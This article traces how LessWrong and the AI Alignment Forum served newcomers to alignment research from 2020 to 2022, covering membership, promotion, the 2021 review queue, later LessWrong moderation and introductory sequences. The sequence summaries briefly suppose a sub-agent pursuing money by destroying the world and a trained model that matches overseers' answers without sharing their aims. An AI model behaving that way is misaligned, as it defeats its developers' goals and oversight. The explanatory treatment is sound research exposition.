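# The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong as entry routes into alignment research, 2020–2022

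## The two sites and the state of alignment training in 2020

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where people publish and discuss written work. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a site about reasoning, and anyone can create an account and post. The team that runs LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum (the Forum) in 2018 solely for alignment research. The Forum publishes work by invited members, and work by other people that a member or administrator has approved. Between 2020 and 2022, someone without a degree or job in the field could use the two sites to start learning alignment research and to show the results to professional researchers.

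Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Patrick LaVictoire described the difficulty in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015): a machine may get stuck on a proxy for the intended goal, and the consequences get worse as machines become more capable. Some researchers run experiments on existing machine-learning models, while others work mainly with definitions, proofs and thought experiments.

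### A small field with few junior places

Few institutions paid anyone to do alignment research in 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had existed since 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, had safety teams. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a Vox article for an estimate of about 50 people in full-time technical work worldwide in 2020, and a presentation for an estimate of fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own estimate for 2022 is about 300, but the range, 99 to 558, is too wide for that figure to be reliable.

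The founding dates are more reliable. Of the eighteen organizations and research groups in that post's table, nine date from 2021 or 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, so someone looking for a job in 2020 could not have applied to them. A follow-up by the same author, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), also puts the start of rapid growth at around 2020, after a slow decade. The author conceded to a reader who remembered 2015 differently that its counts for the early years are too high, because the model uses each organization's present staff count for every year since its founding. Correcting this would lower the estimate for 2020.

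The academic route into alignment research was long and had few places. The 2025 list dates fewer than a dozen university groups or individual professors to 2020 or earlier. JJ Hepburn worked at AI Safety Support, an organization that advised people early in their careers. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection of conversations from the early 2020s, Hepburn described the usual path as an undergraduate degree, a master's in machine learning, and then a doctorate. People who did not get into a prestigious program at one stage had a harder time at the next. Some job advertisements required a PhD, so many people never applied.

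Hepburn had been asking why the main organizations were not twice their size, and he suspected that a lack of money was not the reason. Judging an unknown applicant takes time, and reviewers feared hiring a weak candidate more than missing a strong one. He thought some people were capable but impossible to assess from an application. His example of something nobody could put on the form was "I read Less Wrong a lot."

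Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, told the same interviewer that no existing organization could grow quickly, and that training was the hardest part. In his view, a new researcher needs a working mental model of AI and of the ways it could go wrong. The easiest way to get one is to copy it from somebody who has it, which takes more than reading because the learner has to be able to test the model and see how it responds. If Hubinger was right, good papers were not enough, and newcomers also needed someone to answer their questions. People who could both do research and direct other people's were scarce. Another interviewee, who was anonymous, compared them to the principal investigators who run university laboratories and said that the skills take time to develop. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, which covers a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, includes a chance to work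 with somebody more experienced among the respondents' wishes.

The interviewer warned that his sample was not random and that he had avoided bothering very senior people, so the interviews lean towards people trying to enter the field and those trying to help them. The interviewees did not all agree, and one former independent researcher (someone who works on grants or savings, without an institutional post) named money as the biggest barrier. But Hubinger, who worked at an established institute, and Hepburn, who was helping people outside such institutes, both described a shortage of experienced people's time.

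Several training programs joined the older AI Safety Camp in 2021 and 2022: the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading course in Cambridge, a mentorship program (later SERI MATS) run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, and a program called Refine. In late 2021 or later, MIRI added a note to its research guide, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, telling readers that it was hiring less and was not running its workshops. MIRI recommended several other guides, two of them LessWrong posts, and suggested that people with further questions contact Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research or post on LessWrong.

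### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The idea of using a website to produce safety researchers is older than the Forum. Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, started a mailing list and grew frustrated with how its members reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then worked directly on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed the research required while looking for people to train. From November 2006 he wrote with Robin Hanson on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in early 2009 he used his posts there to seed LessWrong.

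He had grouped many of those posts into sequences. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a sequence as a thematic collection of posts to read in a specific order. The Forum later adopted both the word and the format for its own introductory material.

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, then lost many of its main writers to their own blogs and other projects. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) records that activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took it over and relaunched it on new software. The site had relied on volunteers until then, but now it had full-time developers.

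During the decline MIRI had opened its own site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which it announced on 18 March 2015 in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and reasoning are. One of its problems is how a system that can rewrite itself could trust the rewritten version. Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about such topics on LessWrong. The announcement on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*, gave a practical reason for the move, which was that academics whom MIRI sent there to read about decision theory wondered why the site also had discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

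The narrower site drew objections at once because its list of off-topic subjects included recent advances in AI and machine learning. One reader called it an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and said he would stay away. He argued that companies already ran recommendation engines that showed whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that learning to make even a simple engine follow its makers' values would help people now and inform the theory. A contributor who worked for MIRI replied that such small-scale work would be on topic, and that it can be useful to develop theory ahead of practice. LaVictoire softened some of the wording, but general advances in machine learning remained off-topic unless a writer applied them directly to the forum's own problems.

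Three years later the LessWrong team and the people behind that forum agreed to replace it. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) wrote that the old site was awkward to maintain and that its design made it harder to bring in new researchers. Agent foundations was also only one approach to alignment, and researchers who took other approaches needed to be in contact with one another. According to the EA Forum, the beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October. At the launch the team imported everything from the old forum and redirected its web addresses to the new site.

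Beginners were present from the start, partly by coincidence. Readers of Arnold's announcement asked why so many posts had appeared at once. It was because participants in MIRI's summer fellowship had spent the day writing up ideas for the new site, an exercise meant to get them used to turning ideas into posts. A similar attempt the year before had produced about two posts, and the organizers had not expected so many this time. Several readers complained that the volume was hard to digest.

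### Two aims that pull against each other

The founders wanted the Forum to help established researchers talk to one another and to bring new people into the field. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Habryka treated bringing in new people as a core goal of the design. He promised better introductory content, in three new sequences, and easier ways to join the discussion. He told aspiring researchers that the best thing they could do at the time was to use LessWrong to comment on Forum posts.

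He also acknowledged that most scientific fields have to balance these aims. Specialists make more progress when they can assume that everyone present knows the background. Beginners' questions take up their attention, and too many may lead them to go elsewhere, leaving the beginners with nobody to learn from. But a closed discussion gives newcomers no way to practice or be noticed. The 2015 site had leaned towards the specialists, and Arnold complained that newcomers found it hard to join.

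Any decision about what to let in involves the same conflict. A commenter on *Welcome & FAQ!*, the LessWrong team's August 2021 guide to the Forum, describes the site as a place where researchers should be able to trust that everything they read will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives." A false negative is good work that the Forum turns away. An established reader loses little by it, since there is plenty else to read, but the rejected piece may be the one that would have got an unknown author noticed.

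During the beta, the team asked 34 of the first users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant one every week or two. New theoretical research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Clearer explanations of earlier research, which newcomers most need, averaged 3.7, and informal discussion of basic background questions 3.3. These users wanted explanations fairly often, but new research somewhat more often. The sample is tiny and the gap is modest.

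The designers let both groups read the same posts but separated the conversations about them. Anyone on LessWrong could comment on a Forum post, but the Forum would show only members' comments and any others accepted there. One LessWrong user objected to the special marks on approved people and their votes, writing, "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us." Another asked whether Forum authors would ignore what people wrote on LessWrong. The team was still working out how to handle this, but reported that Forum authors had asked for an easier way to find the LessWrong comments, which suggests that at least some of them were reading those comments.

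### One database, two views

The two sites have separate web addresses but share their software, user accounts and a single database. Both consist of posts, which are articles of any length, and readers' comments beneath them. When a member publishes a post on the Forum, the software automatically cross-posts it to LessWrong. If a student with only an ordinary LessWrong account comments there to point out a gap in the argument, every LessWrong reader can see the comment, but Forum readers cannot. If a member or administrator then promotes the comment, it also appears on the Forum, and the student can reply to responses there.

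Everything on the Forum is therefore also on LessWrong, where it makes up less than half of the content. One user commenting on the beta imagined that the Forum might someday be just a filter restricting LessWrong to a chosen set of people, which is already close to how it works for readers. Adding the two sites' totals together would count every Forum post twice.

The two sites keep separate scores for karma, the reputation that posts, comments and users earn from readers' votes. LessWrong displays a main score that combines votes from both sites and, next to it, a second score from the Forum alone. The Forum displays only its own score. A newcomer whose post reaches the Forum can thus compare how general readers rated it with how the smaller group of alignment researchers did, and the two ratings can differ a good deal.

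According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Forum between its launch and August 2021, or roughly two posts a day with four or five comments each. It is unclear whether the totals include material imported from the older site. The comment figure probably understates the discussion, because replies that stayed on LessWrong would not count as Forum comments. Several hundred is far more than the 50 or so people in full-time technical work in 2020, but the Forum's count covers almost three years and includes anyone who contributed, whether or not alignment was their job.

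## Who could post: accounts, promotion and membership

Several hundred people had contributed to the Forum by August 2021, but most were not members. The LessWrong team's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at 50 to 100 people. Other contributors' work appeared there mainly because a member or administrator had promoted it from LessWrong.

Being allowed to post on LessWrong, having work on the Alignment Forum, being able to reply there, and being a member of the Forum were four separate things. People often confused the first with the others, and before August 2021 the two sites did little to explain the difference.

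| Permission | Who had it before August 2021 | Who had it from August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Posting and commenting on LessWrong | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account |
| Having a post or comment appear on the Forum | Members, and anyone whose LessWrong post or comment a member or administrator promoted | The same people, plus anyone whose direct submission the administrators accepted |
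| Replying on the Forum to comments on one's own work | The main author, but not a co-author who was not a member | The author |
| Posting and commenting anywhere on the Forum without review, and promoting other people's work | Members | Members |

### Members as curators

Members could promote other people's work to the Forum, and members' votes counted towards its separate karma score. An administrator explained in 2021 that this made members more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. The closest academic roles the administrator could think of were journal editor and conference committee member.

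Working on alignment professionally did not qualify anyone for membership, even if the work was very good, partly because members had the power to promote content. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's work. The best way to become a member was to write many good alignment posts on LessWrong and join the discussions there, so that members kept promoting these contributions. The team did not expect the group to grow quickly. A board of representatives from the main alignment organizations, with some independent members, oversaw major decisions about the site.

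Someone starting out had little reason to aim for membership. Getting a single post or comment promoted was more realistic, because it took one person's approval, while membership took enthusiasm from several people. Promotion also let the author reply to Forum readers who commented on that piece.

### Early questions about invitations

Within the Forum's first two years, people were asking how to join. One LessWrong user noted that the site had an application link but gave little detail about the work that would earn an invitation. The user was happy for moderators to use their own judgment, but thought people would work towards the standard if they knew it.

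The administrator who was about to take over admissions replied that for a while nobody had been paying attention to promotions or new members. Before a writing day at MIRI's summer program, the administrator went through old applications and approved three or four people. A new member asked the reason for the approvals, because others wanted to know how to get approved. The administrator listed three usual ways in: writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, doing alignment work that the administrator already knew and liked, or attending an event whose participants the team thought should be members. Only the first was open to someone with no contacts and no reputation, and the administrator found it hard to describe a good comment beyond asking, "would I reliably promote content like this?"

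Promotion was just as hard to predict. Another LessWrong user found that one of their posts, a comparison of decision theories, had been promoted to the Forum, while several they considered more relevant had not. They asked for an explanation of how promotion worked or some control over it. Otherwise, they wanted everything of theirs removed from the Forum, because their profile there would mislead visitors about their work. They could not tell whether every moderator had read the omitted posts and rejected them or whether nobody had looked at them.

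When a non-member's post was missing from the Forum, one administrator thought the more likely reason was that nobody had looked at it. At that time only eight people could move a non-member's post to the Forum. Ordinary members could suggest one, and a single administrator usually dealt with the suggestions. One of the people who could move posts admitted to using the power "pretty haphazardly" and could not remember promoting a post they had not known about before it went up. The people who decided might therefore never read an unknown author's post, so its absence from the Forum was weak evidence about its quality.

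Comments were easier to get onto the Alignment Forum than posts. Any Forum member could move a LessWrong comment there, and the software moved it automatically when a member replied to it from the Forum. The administrator had the impression that most comments got there through these replies, so a commenter's best chance was to write something a member would want to answer.

By 2021, members could officially promote both posts and comments, but an administrator confirmed that a few members did almost all of the promoting. One member wrote that year that they had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and that they were surprised to hear promotion described as part of a member's role.

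### An outsider's comment before August 2021

In early 2021, visitors to the Forum who had not logged in saw a comment box with a submit button. When they pressed the button, they had to log in, and if they used an ordinary account, the box then disappeared along with their comment. An administrator later called this a software fault. Those who logged in before writing anything saw a message that an administrator had to approve them before they could comment, with no mention that they could comment on the same post on LessWrong.

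If the engineer found the LessWrong copy and commented there, the comment could still reach the Forum by promotion or through a member's reply. According to the administrator, relevant and high-quality comments were usually moved within a day. If nobody moved the comment, the engineer got no notice or explanation. The team answered questions sent through the site's chat button, usually within 24 hours, but only one or two people a month used it to ask about promotion.

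The system worked tolerably for people who understood it, but even some insiders did not understand it. One person who had used the Forum for some time wrote in 2021 that they had not known LessWrong comments regularly appeared there. A Forum member had never noticed the guide that the team kept permanently on the front page.

### Peter Hase's complaint

The most detailed account of being restricted by these rules comes from Peter Hase, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who already had work on the Forum. In April 2021, he and Owen Shen, of the University of California, San Diego, published *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*. The review summarizes 70 papers on interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, lists another 90 and gives opinions on several areas of the field. Shen was a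 Forum member but Hase was not, so Hase could not answer comments on his own post when it was published.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (Hase, 2021), published later that spring, described what had led up to this. Hase had applied through the Forum's website in 2020 and heard nothing. He applied again, adding that he did interpretability research and was partway through a PhD, and again heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a LessWrong team member he knew, who replied that the two could publish the review on LessWrong and the team could then promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Forum directly.

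Hase applied a third time, explaining that he was writing with a member, and got no answer. Shen asked again a week before they published. Hase learned only then that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the team promoted them. The team offered to list him as a co-author and to copy his LessWrong comments to the Forum, which would have let him join the discussion indirectly. Shen handled the comments and corrections.

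A week or two after publication, Shen asked whether the review had changed the team's mind. It had not, and the person he reached expected most of Hase's future posts to get to the Forum through LessWrong anyway. Nobody turned out to be responsible for admitting members. This person did not want to decide alone and was too busy to look into it for a few weeks. They suggested trying somebody else, but Hase wrote his complaint instead.

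He concluded that membership standards should be easy to find, since he had learned them only about six months after first applying. He was also troubled that he could communicate with the team only through a friend, because an applicant without such a contact would have had no way to reach it. He accepted that the Forum needed a standard, but asked the team to publish it along with a way to reach someone accountable.

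Hase also thought that a forum that had in practice been closed for six months or more was probably losing useful contributors, and that academics might take AI safety less seriously if they found out. He wrote that candidates for professorships already avoided long-term AI safety in their job talks because they expected it to lose them an offer. He did not see why LessWrong, which he regarded as a site about rationality, should be the way into a research forum. He had an academic audience of his own and had not wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong. He also worried about political associations, because the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essays LessWrong featured prominently, had become controversial after coverage in the New York Times.

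Hase was unusually well placed, with a relevant specialty, a finished piece of work and a co-author who was a member, but he still took months to find out how the system worked. His case alone is not enough to estimate how many good researchers the Forum missed.

### The administrator's answers

An administrator apologized under the post and explained that the applications had gone unanswered because the team did not treat them as applications. The team decided on its own when to invite people, and then consulted the forms for information. The application page warned that the Forum accepted very few new members and that most people should post on LessWrong. But it did not tell applicants not to expect a reply, and the administrator agreed that the team should make this clearer. Hase answered that he had pressed a submit button on an application and expected a response.

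The administrator also thought that Shen's personal connection had slowed things down. Shen had used Facebook Messenger to contact somebody only loosely involved with the Forum, who treated the messages as chat between friends. The chat button on the site would have reached an administrator directly, but Hase had not known what it was for, and Shen had turned it off years earlier and forgotten about it. A stranger who used the button might have got a reply sooner than Shen did, which partly answers the charge of unequal access, though it does not help strangers who had no way of knowing about this route.

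Co-authors could not reply to comments on their posts because nobody had extended that right beyond the main author. This was a mistake, and the administrator promised a fix within the week.

The administrator still insisted that the Forum should be closed. Before the launch, the team had talked to researchers, and almost all had refused to take part in an open online forum because they expected low quality. For them, the restriction was nearly the whole value of the site. The connection with LessWrong let outsiders comment without filling the Forum with comments that members did not want to read. It also kept the site going, because many of the researchers already visited LessWrong often. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people remembered to check another website.

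Much of the disagreement was over what "closed" meant. The administrator considered the Forum more open than academic publishing because anyone could read the discussion, and anyone could comment on LessWrong and expect a response, while most journals have no comments. Hase meant that an outsider could not join the discussion where it was taking place. He compared this with conferences, where anybody can submit a paper and, if the reviewers accept it, attend and talk to people. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the review onto the Forum and discuss it.

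Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, suggested that how open the Forum looks depends on what it is compared with. It looks open compared with the conversations around a conference poster, which are usually private, but closed compared with the published proceedings, to which anyone may submit. Hase's review was close to a publishable literature survey, so the comparison with proceedings suits his case better. For a newcomer asking a question about somebody else's post, the comparison with conversations is fairer, and on that measure LessWrong gave outsiders more access than academia did.

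Hase also asked whether his record met the standard for membership. The team had decided that it did not yet, although the administrator thought the review was great. He would probably have needed some more highly relevant papers or very good references. The administrator conceded that the team might have a blind spot. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer-science venues, so much of their work appeared where the team was not looking. Work on agent foundations had fewer such outlets and was more likely to appear on the team's own sites. A standard that relied on what administrators and members already knew would therefore have favored researchers working on the Forum's older subjects.

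Another person who had helped design the arrangement wrote that it was clearly not working. The plan had been to set a very high, and therefore opaque, standard for membership and to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. That only worked if non-members felt comfortable posting on LessWrong and could count on someone to promote their posts. Hase described the actual experience as "a waiting-and-hoping game."

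### The review queue of August 2021

Hase wanted outsiders to be able to ask for promotion and to get a reason if the answer was no. The administrator had already considered a submission queue and disliked the idea, estimating that giving feedback on every piece would occupy two or three people full-time. An ordinary queue is also hard on authors, who may spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a single reader, and then learn that the site does not want it. Authors get angry when this happens, and moderators who face enough anger either lower their standards or shut outsiders out completely.

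Trial memberships seemed even worse to the administrator, because people hate losing something they already have. The administrator remembered internships that were unlikely to lead to a job and still ended in frustration with the organization. Hase responded that a community unwilling to hold trials would seem to other researchers not to want to grow. He also proposed a separate channel on the Forum for new posters, so that outsiders would not have to go through LessWrong. The administrator replied that the team was already overstretched and that sharing software and moderation with LessWrong saved a great deal of work.

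Hase thought the administrator had misjudged what made people angry. If the site promised only a one-sentence explanation, Hase expected some authors to complain, but they would still be less frustrated than authors who got no reason.

By the end of the exchange, the administrator had sketched a queue that would promise a decision within three business days, but warned that the team would drop it if it became too much work. One reader suggested letting Forum members do the reviewing, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. The administrator preferred to run the queue in-house for a few months first to see what went wrong.

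The queue opened in August 2021. That September, the engineer could have submitted a comment about the same error directly on the Forum. It would have appeared immediately on LessWrong, where anyone could discuss it and the engineer could edit it. Within three days, the engineer would have heard whether the comment had been accepted to the Forum. A rejection came with an explanation of at least one sentence, and the comment stayed on LessWrong either way.

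This design met most of the administrator's objections. LessWrong readers could respond to a post immediately, so authors no longer waited without feedback, and a rejected post still had an audience. The team could also use those responses to save work. *Welcome & FAQ!* explained that a submission several members were already discussing on LessWrong was probably a good fit for the Forum. The one-sentence minimum was the standard Hase had used as his example.

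The team also put the rules where people would see them. During the argument with Hase, one participant had pointed out that most people do not read manuals and that a site should explain how it works when somebody tries to do something. The AI Alignment Forum does this with a notice that non-members see when they submit a post or comment. The notice covers the three-day limit, the explanation and the publication on LessWrong, and links to the longer guide.

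Membership did not become easier to get. The team now described the standard more openly, but still published no acceptance rate and no examples of a sufficient record, which Hase had asked for. His objection to LessWrong also remained, since anything an outsider submitted to the Forum still appeared on LessWrong. The administrator had considered letting authors choose "the Forum or nowhere" but thought it would be messy.

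The guide did not report how many submissions the queue received or how often the team met its deadline, so it is hard to judge how much difference the queue made in practice. The main gain for beginners was a definite answer, since after August 2021 even an author whose submission was rejected knew that somebody had looked at it.

### Tighter rules on LessWrong from 2023

The Forum's rules have barely changed since. In 2026 its About page was still the guide from August 2021, with the same high bar for membership and the same two routes for non-members. It also repeated the figure of 50 to 100 members, which may be out of date. In about 2023 an administrator suggested that the team might rename the Forum, start a broader one or close it, because the field had outgrown the group the site was built for. The Forum was still running in 2026.

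LessWrong changed much more. In April 2023 its moderators wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument. This trend had been building for a few years and had become much stronger in the preceding months. Until then, a moderator could let a poor first post through for readers to vote down, which wasted their time, or block it without anyone else knowing, which left no check on the moderator's judgment.

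The team responded by rejecting more submissions and publishing the ones it rejected. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explained in 2023 that a moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Rejected pieces go on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check the moderators' decisions. One of the standard reasons is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content," where "101-level" means introductory. It also argued that newcomers should find the new system less frightening than the old one, since quick feedback from the team hurts less than downvotes from many readers.

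The new filter was strict. During its first weeks, a moderator reported rejecting around nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. If the two counts cover roughly the same people, about four in five comments failed. One reader of the public list found an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. The reader also found beginners' questions and amateur fiction about AI, which they thought would be fine once a month but too much every day.

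Some rejected authors disagreed. In August 2023 one complained on the EA Forum that moderators had found their post on measuring AI alignment too simple and then, after a revision, too complicated. A moderator had declined to read it closely enough to judge it in detail, and the author was banned after trying again in an open thread. The author took this as evidence of an echo chamber. An EA Forum reader who looked at the post found it scattered and hard to follow. This supports the moderators' view of its quality, but the author could not have learned from that comment how to write an acceptable post.

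In June, LessWrong also began limiting how often people could post. Raemon (2023), in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, wanted most newcomers to start without noticing the limits, and anyone writing poor comments to slow down and learn the site's norms. LessWrong restricted new users with little karma to three comments a day and two posts a week. Users with negative total karma could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. A single downvote could put a new user below zero, and Raemon accepted that this would sometimes be unfair.

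LessWrong now tells newcomers about some of these conditions in a message shown before their first post. The moderators call a first post "a bit like an application" to a university and warn that they hold writing about AI to a particularly high standard. They give the starting limit as three comments a day and one post a week, slightly stricter than the rule of June 2023. One reader objected that such a message would make careful people delay too long over a first post. Raemon also worried that the most conscientious newcomers, who were also the most likely to write something good, would be the most anxious. In its *New User's Guide*, published in 2023, LessWrong tries to reassure newcomers that the bar is not very high in many ways, and that it is much lower in the open threads, monthly discussions where people can ask questions or try out an idea.

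In 2026 the team added rules about text written by language models. Established users must put such text in labeled blocks, and software rejects posts that appear to contain too much of it elsewhere. First-time users may use almost none. People who do not write English fluently may still draft in their own language and have a model translate the draft word for word.

Someone who joined LessWrong in 2021 to write a rough first post about alignment therefore had an easier start than someone doing the same in 2026. According to the Forum's notice, a non-member's submission will appear on LessWrong immediately. But under the stricter rules, LessWrong's moderators check first submissions before anyone else can see them, so a person whose first ever post goes to the Forum probably has to wait for that check.

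## Introductory sequences as a reading course

A newcomer in 2021 could post on LessWrong without permission, but needed to know a good deal before a member would want to promote the post. The LessWrong team offered a reading list for this in *Welcome & FAQ!*, which recommended four sequences to people starting out in alignment research: *Embedded Agency* by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, *Iterated Amplification* by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo, who had previously worked at DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.) Readers could leave questions in the comments, and the team suggested that they afterwards write up some of their own thoughts and share them on LessWrong for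 feedback.

### A reading order without a class

A textbook usually has exercises, and a taught course adds a teacher, classmates who read the same chapter in the same week, and a test of some kind. A sequence has none of these unless its author adds them. Unlike a folder of research papers, it does have a fixed order, and readers can question the author in the comments under each post, though the author does not have to answer.

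Readers comment on some posts far more than others. In the first part of Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018), the post that defines "AI alignment" has 73 comments on the Forum, while the other three posts have eight in total.

When the first sequences came out in autumn 2018, reading them was more like taking a course. The AI Alignment Forum team promised new posts daily for six to eight weeks in its launch announcement, and Christiano ended his preface by saying that a post from Shah's sequence would appear the next day. Early readers got the same text at the same time, while the authors were still paying attention to the replies. The team had worked with researchers to produce these introductions and hoped they would become a major way into the field. Someone who followed the list in late 2021 was mostly reading an archive, alone and at their own pace.

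### Agents inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant ask how a machine could choose well when it is part of the world it is choosing about. According to MIRI's page for the work, there is a full text and a shorter, hand-drawn version, and they substantially updated every version in August 2020.

In the text version, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) begin with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself and may do it badly.

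A good theory exists for Alexei. It is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that simpler environments count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, which means that AIXI could not be part of any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory for Emmy, and they divide what is missing into four overlapping subproblems:

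- **Decision theory:** how Emmy can compare several actions when she will only ever take one of them.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can reason about a world too big for any of her hypotheses to describe fully.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can build a more intelligent successor that still pursues her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep parts of herself from working against her. An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that make money by destroying the world.

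Their worked example for decision theory is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, the usual calculation of what the $10 would be worth breaks down. For any outcome B of an action A that the agent knows it will not take, the formula gives

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0 / 0.

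An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y." If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." The argument then goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof of S, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
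2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's own proof system can show this.
5. Löb's theorem states that a system which can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So there is a proof of S, and the agent takes the $5.

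Löb's theorem is □(□S → S) → □S, where □ means "it is provable that." More time to think makes the problem worse, because it lets the agent find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the agent take $10 by default and $5 in response to a proof. If the agent acted on the first proof it found, its choice would depend on the order of its search.

"Embedded Agency" describes itself as an informal survey, but it is difficult for readers who are not comfortable with conditional probability and with proofs about what is provable. Someone who finished it would know what several open problems were and could move on to MIRI's reading list, which covers the topics in the same order, but would not have practiced solving any problems. A person planning study materials for agent foundations later compared the subject to a map of a whole mountain range that comes with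 instructions to get to the top and a "good luck."

The first illustrated post, *Embedded Agents*, helped some readers. One commented that they now had some understanding of what MIRI's work on agent foundations was about. Another asked how much of the alignment problem this was and what the other big parts were. The reply only partly answered this, and a beginner who started with this post would have had the same question.

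### Supervising a more capable system

Christiano's sequence is about how to train models. Developers often do this by having people judge a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge. He proposes having people judge them with help from earlier models.

Suppose a lawyer can check one clause of a contract but not all 300 pages. Developers first train an assistant, A₀, to check single clauses as the lawyer would. The lawyer then gives each clause in a chapter to a copy of A₀ and combines the answers into a verdict on the chapter. Developers train a new assistant, A₁, to reach the same verdict in one step. With several copies of A₁, the lawyer can check the whole contract, and the developers can train A₂ on the result. In general, Aₙ₊₁ learns to do what a human can do with a team of Aₙ. If the first assistant is aligned, and neither the teamwork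 nor the training introduces a bad goal, then by induction every later assistant is aligned too.

Both conditions could fail. Some questions may not divide into parts that a weaker assistant can handle, and a model might learn to match the team's answers without sharing its aims. In the preface, Christiano presented the approach as a preliminary research program, but also as the most concrete framework available for aligning powerful machine learning. The comments on the preface now begin with a reader's question, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

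Christiano expected his iterated amplification sequence to be easier for people who already knew some machine learning, statistics and online learning (where a system learns from data as it arrives) and had read other alignment work. People without this background could reasonably start anyway and skip the parts they could not follow. He also suggested that some readers might begin with the third section, which he described as the core, and go back if they got lost. He wanted readers to be able to follow most public discussion of the topic afterwards. A motivated beginner could probably reach this modest goal.

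The questioner had come from the Forum's reading list. They had enjoyed the first few articles, but noticed that many dated from 2018 and that Christiano seemed to have moved on to something else in a 2021 article. Christiano replied that he still considered iterated amplification a plausible way to train very capable systems, but thought there were limits on what such systems could learn to do. These limits had led him to imitative generalization, a related method that rested on very similar assumptions and also did not cover every case. He was now concentrating on the hardest cases. He objected to the word "paradigm" because he regarded all of these as training strategies within one overall approach.

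No textbook would have given the reader this answer, which came from the person best placed to give it. But a beginner who didn't notice the dates would have finished the sequence with an outdated idea of what Christiano was working on.

### Human values and the general case for concern

Shah wrote parts of *Value Learning* and compiled the rest from other people's work. The sequence starts with the idea that a machine could watch what people do, work out what they value and then pursue that. The difficulty is that people make mistakes. Someone who gives away their queen in chess may want to win and have blundered, or may want to lose and have played well, perhaps because the opponent is a child. Both explanations predict the same move. In general, any behavior fits both a perfectly rational person with one set of values and a perfectly irrational person with the opposite set, so more observation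 will not reveal which values the person holds. The machine also needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and if these are mistaken, it may competently pursue the wrong values.

Shah then asks whether an advanced AI must have a single fixed goal, and considers narrower aims, such as learning what a person wants from one task. It helps to know what a utility function is (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), but most of the argument is in ordinary language. Someone who had read the sequence could explain why "let the machine learn our values" is the start of a research problem, and would be ready for papers on inferring goals from behavior.

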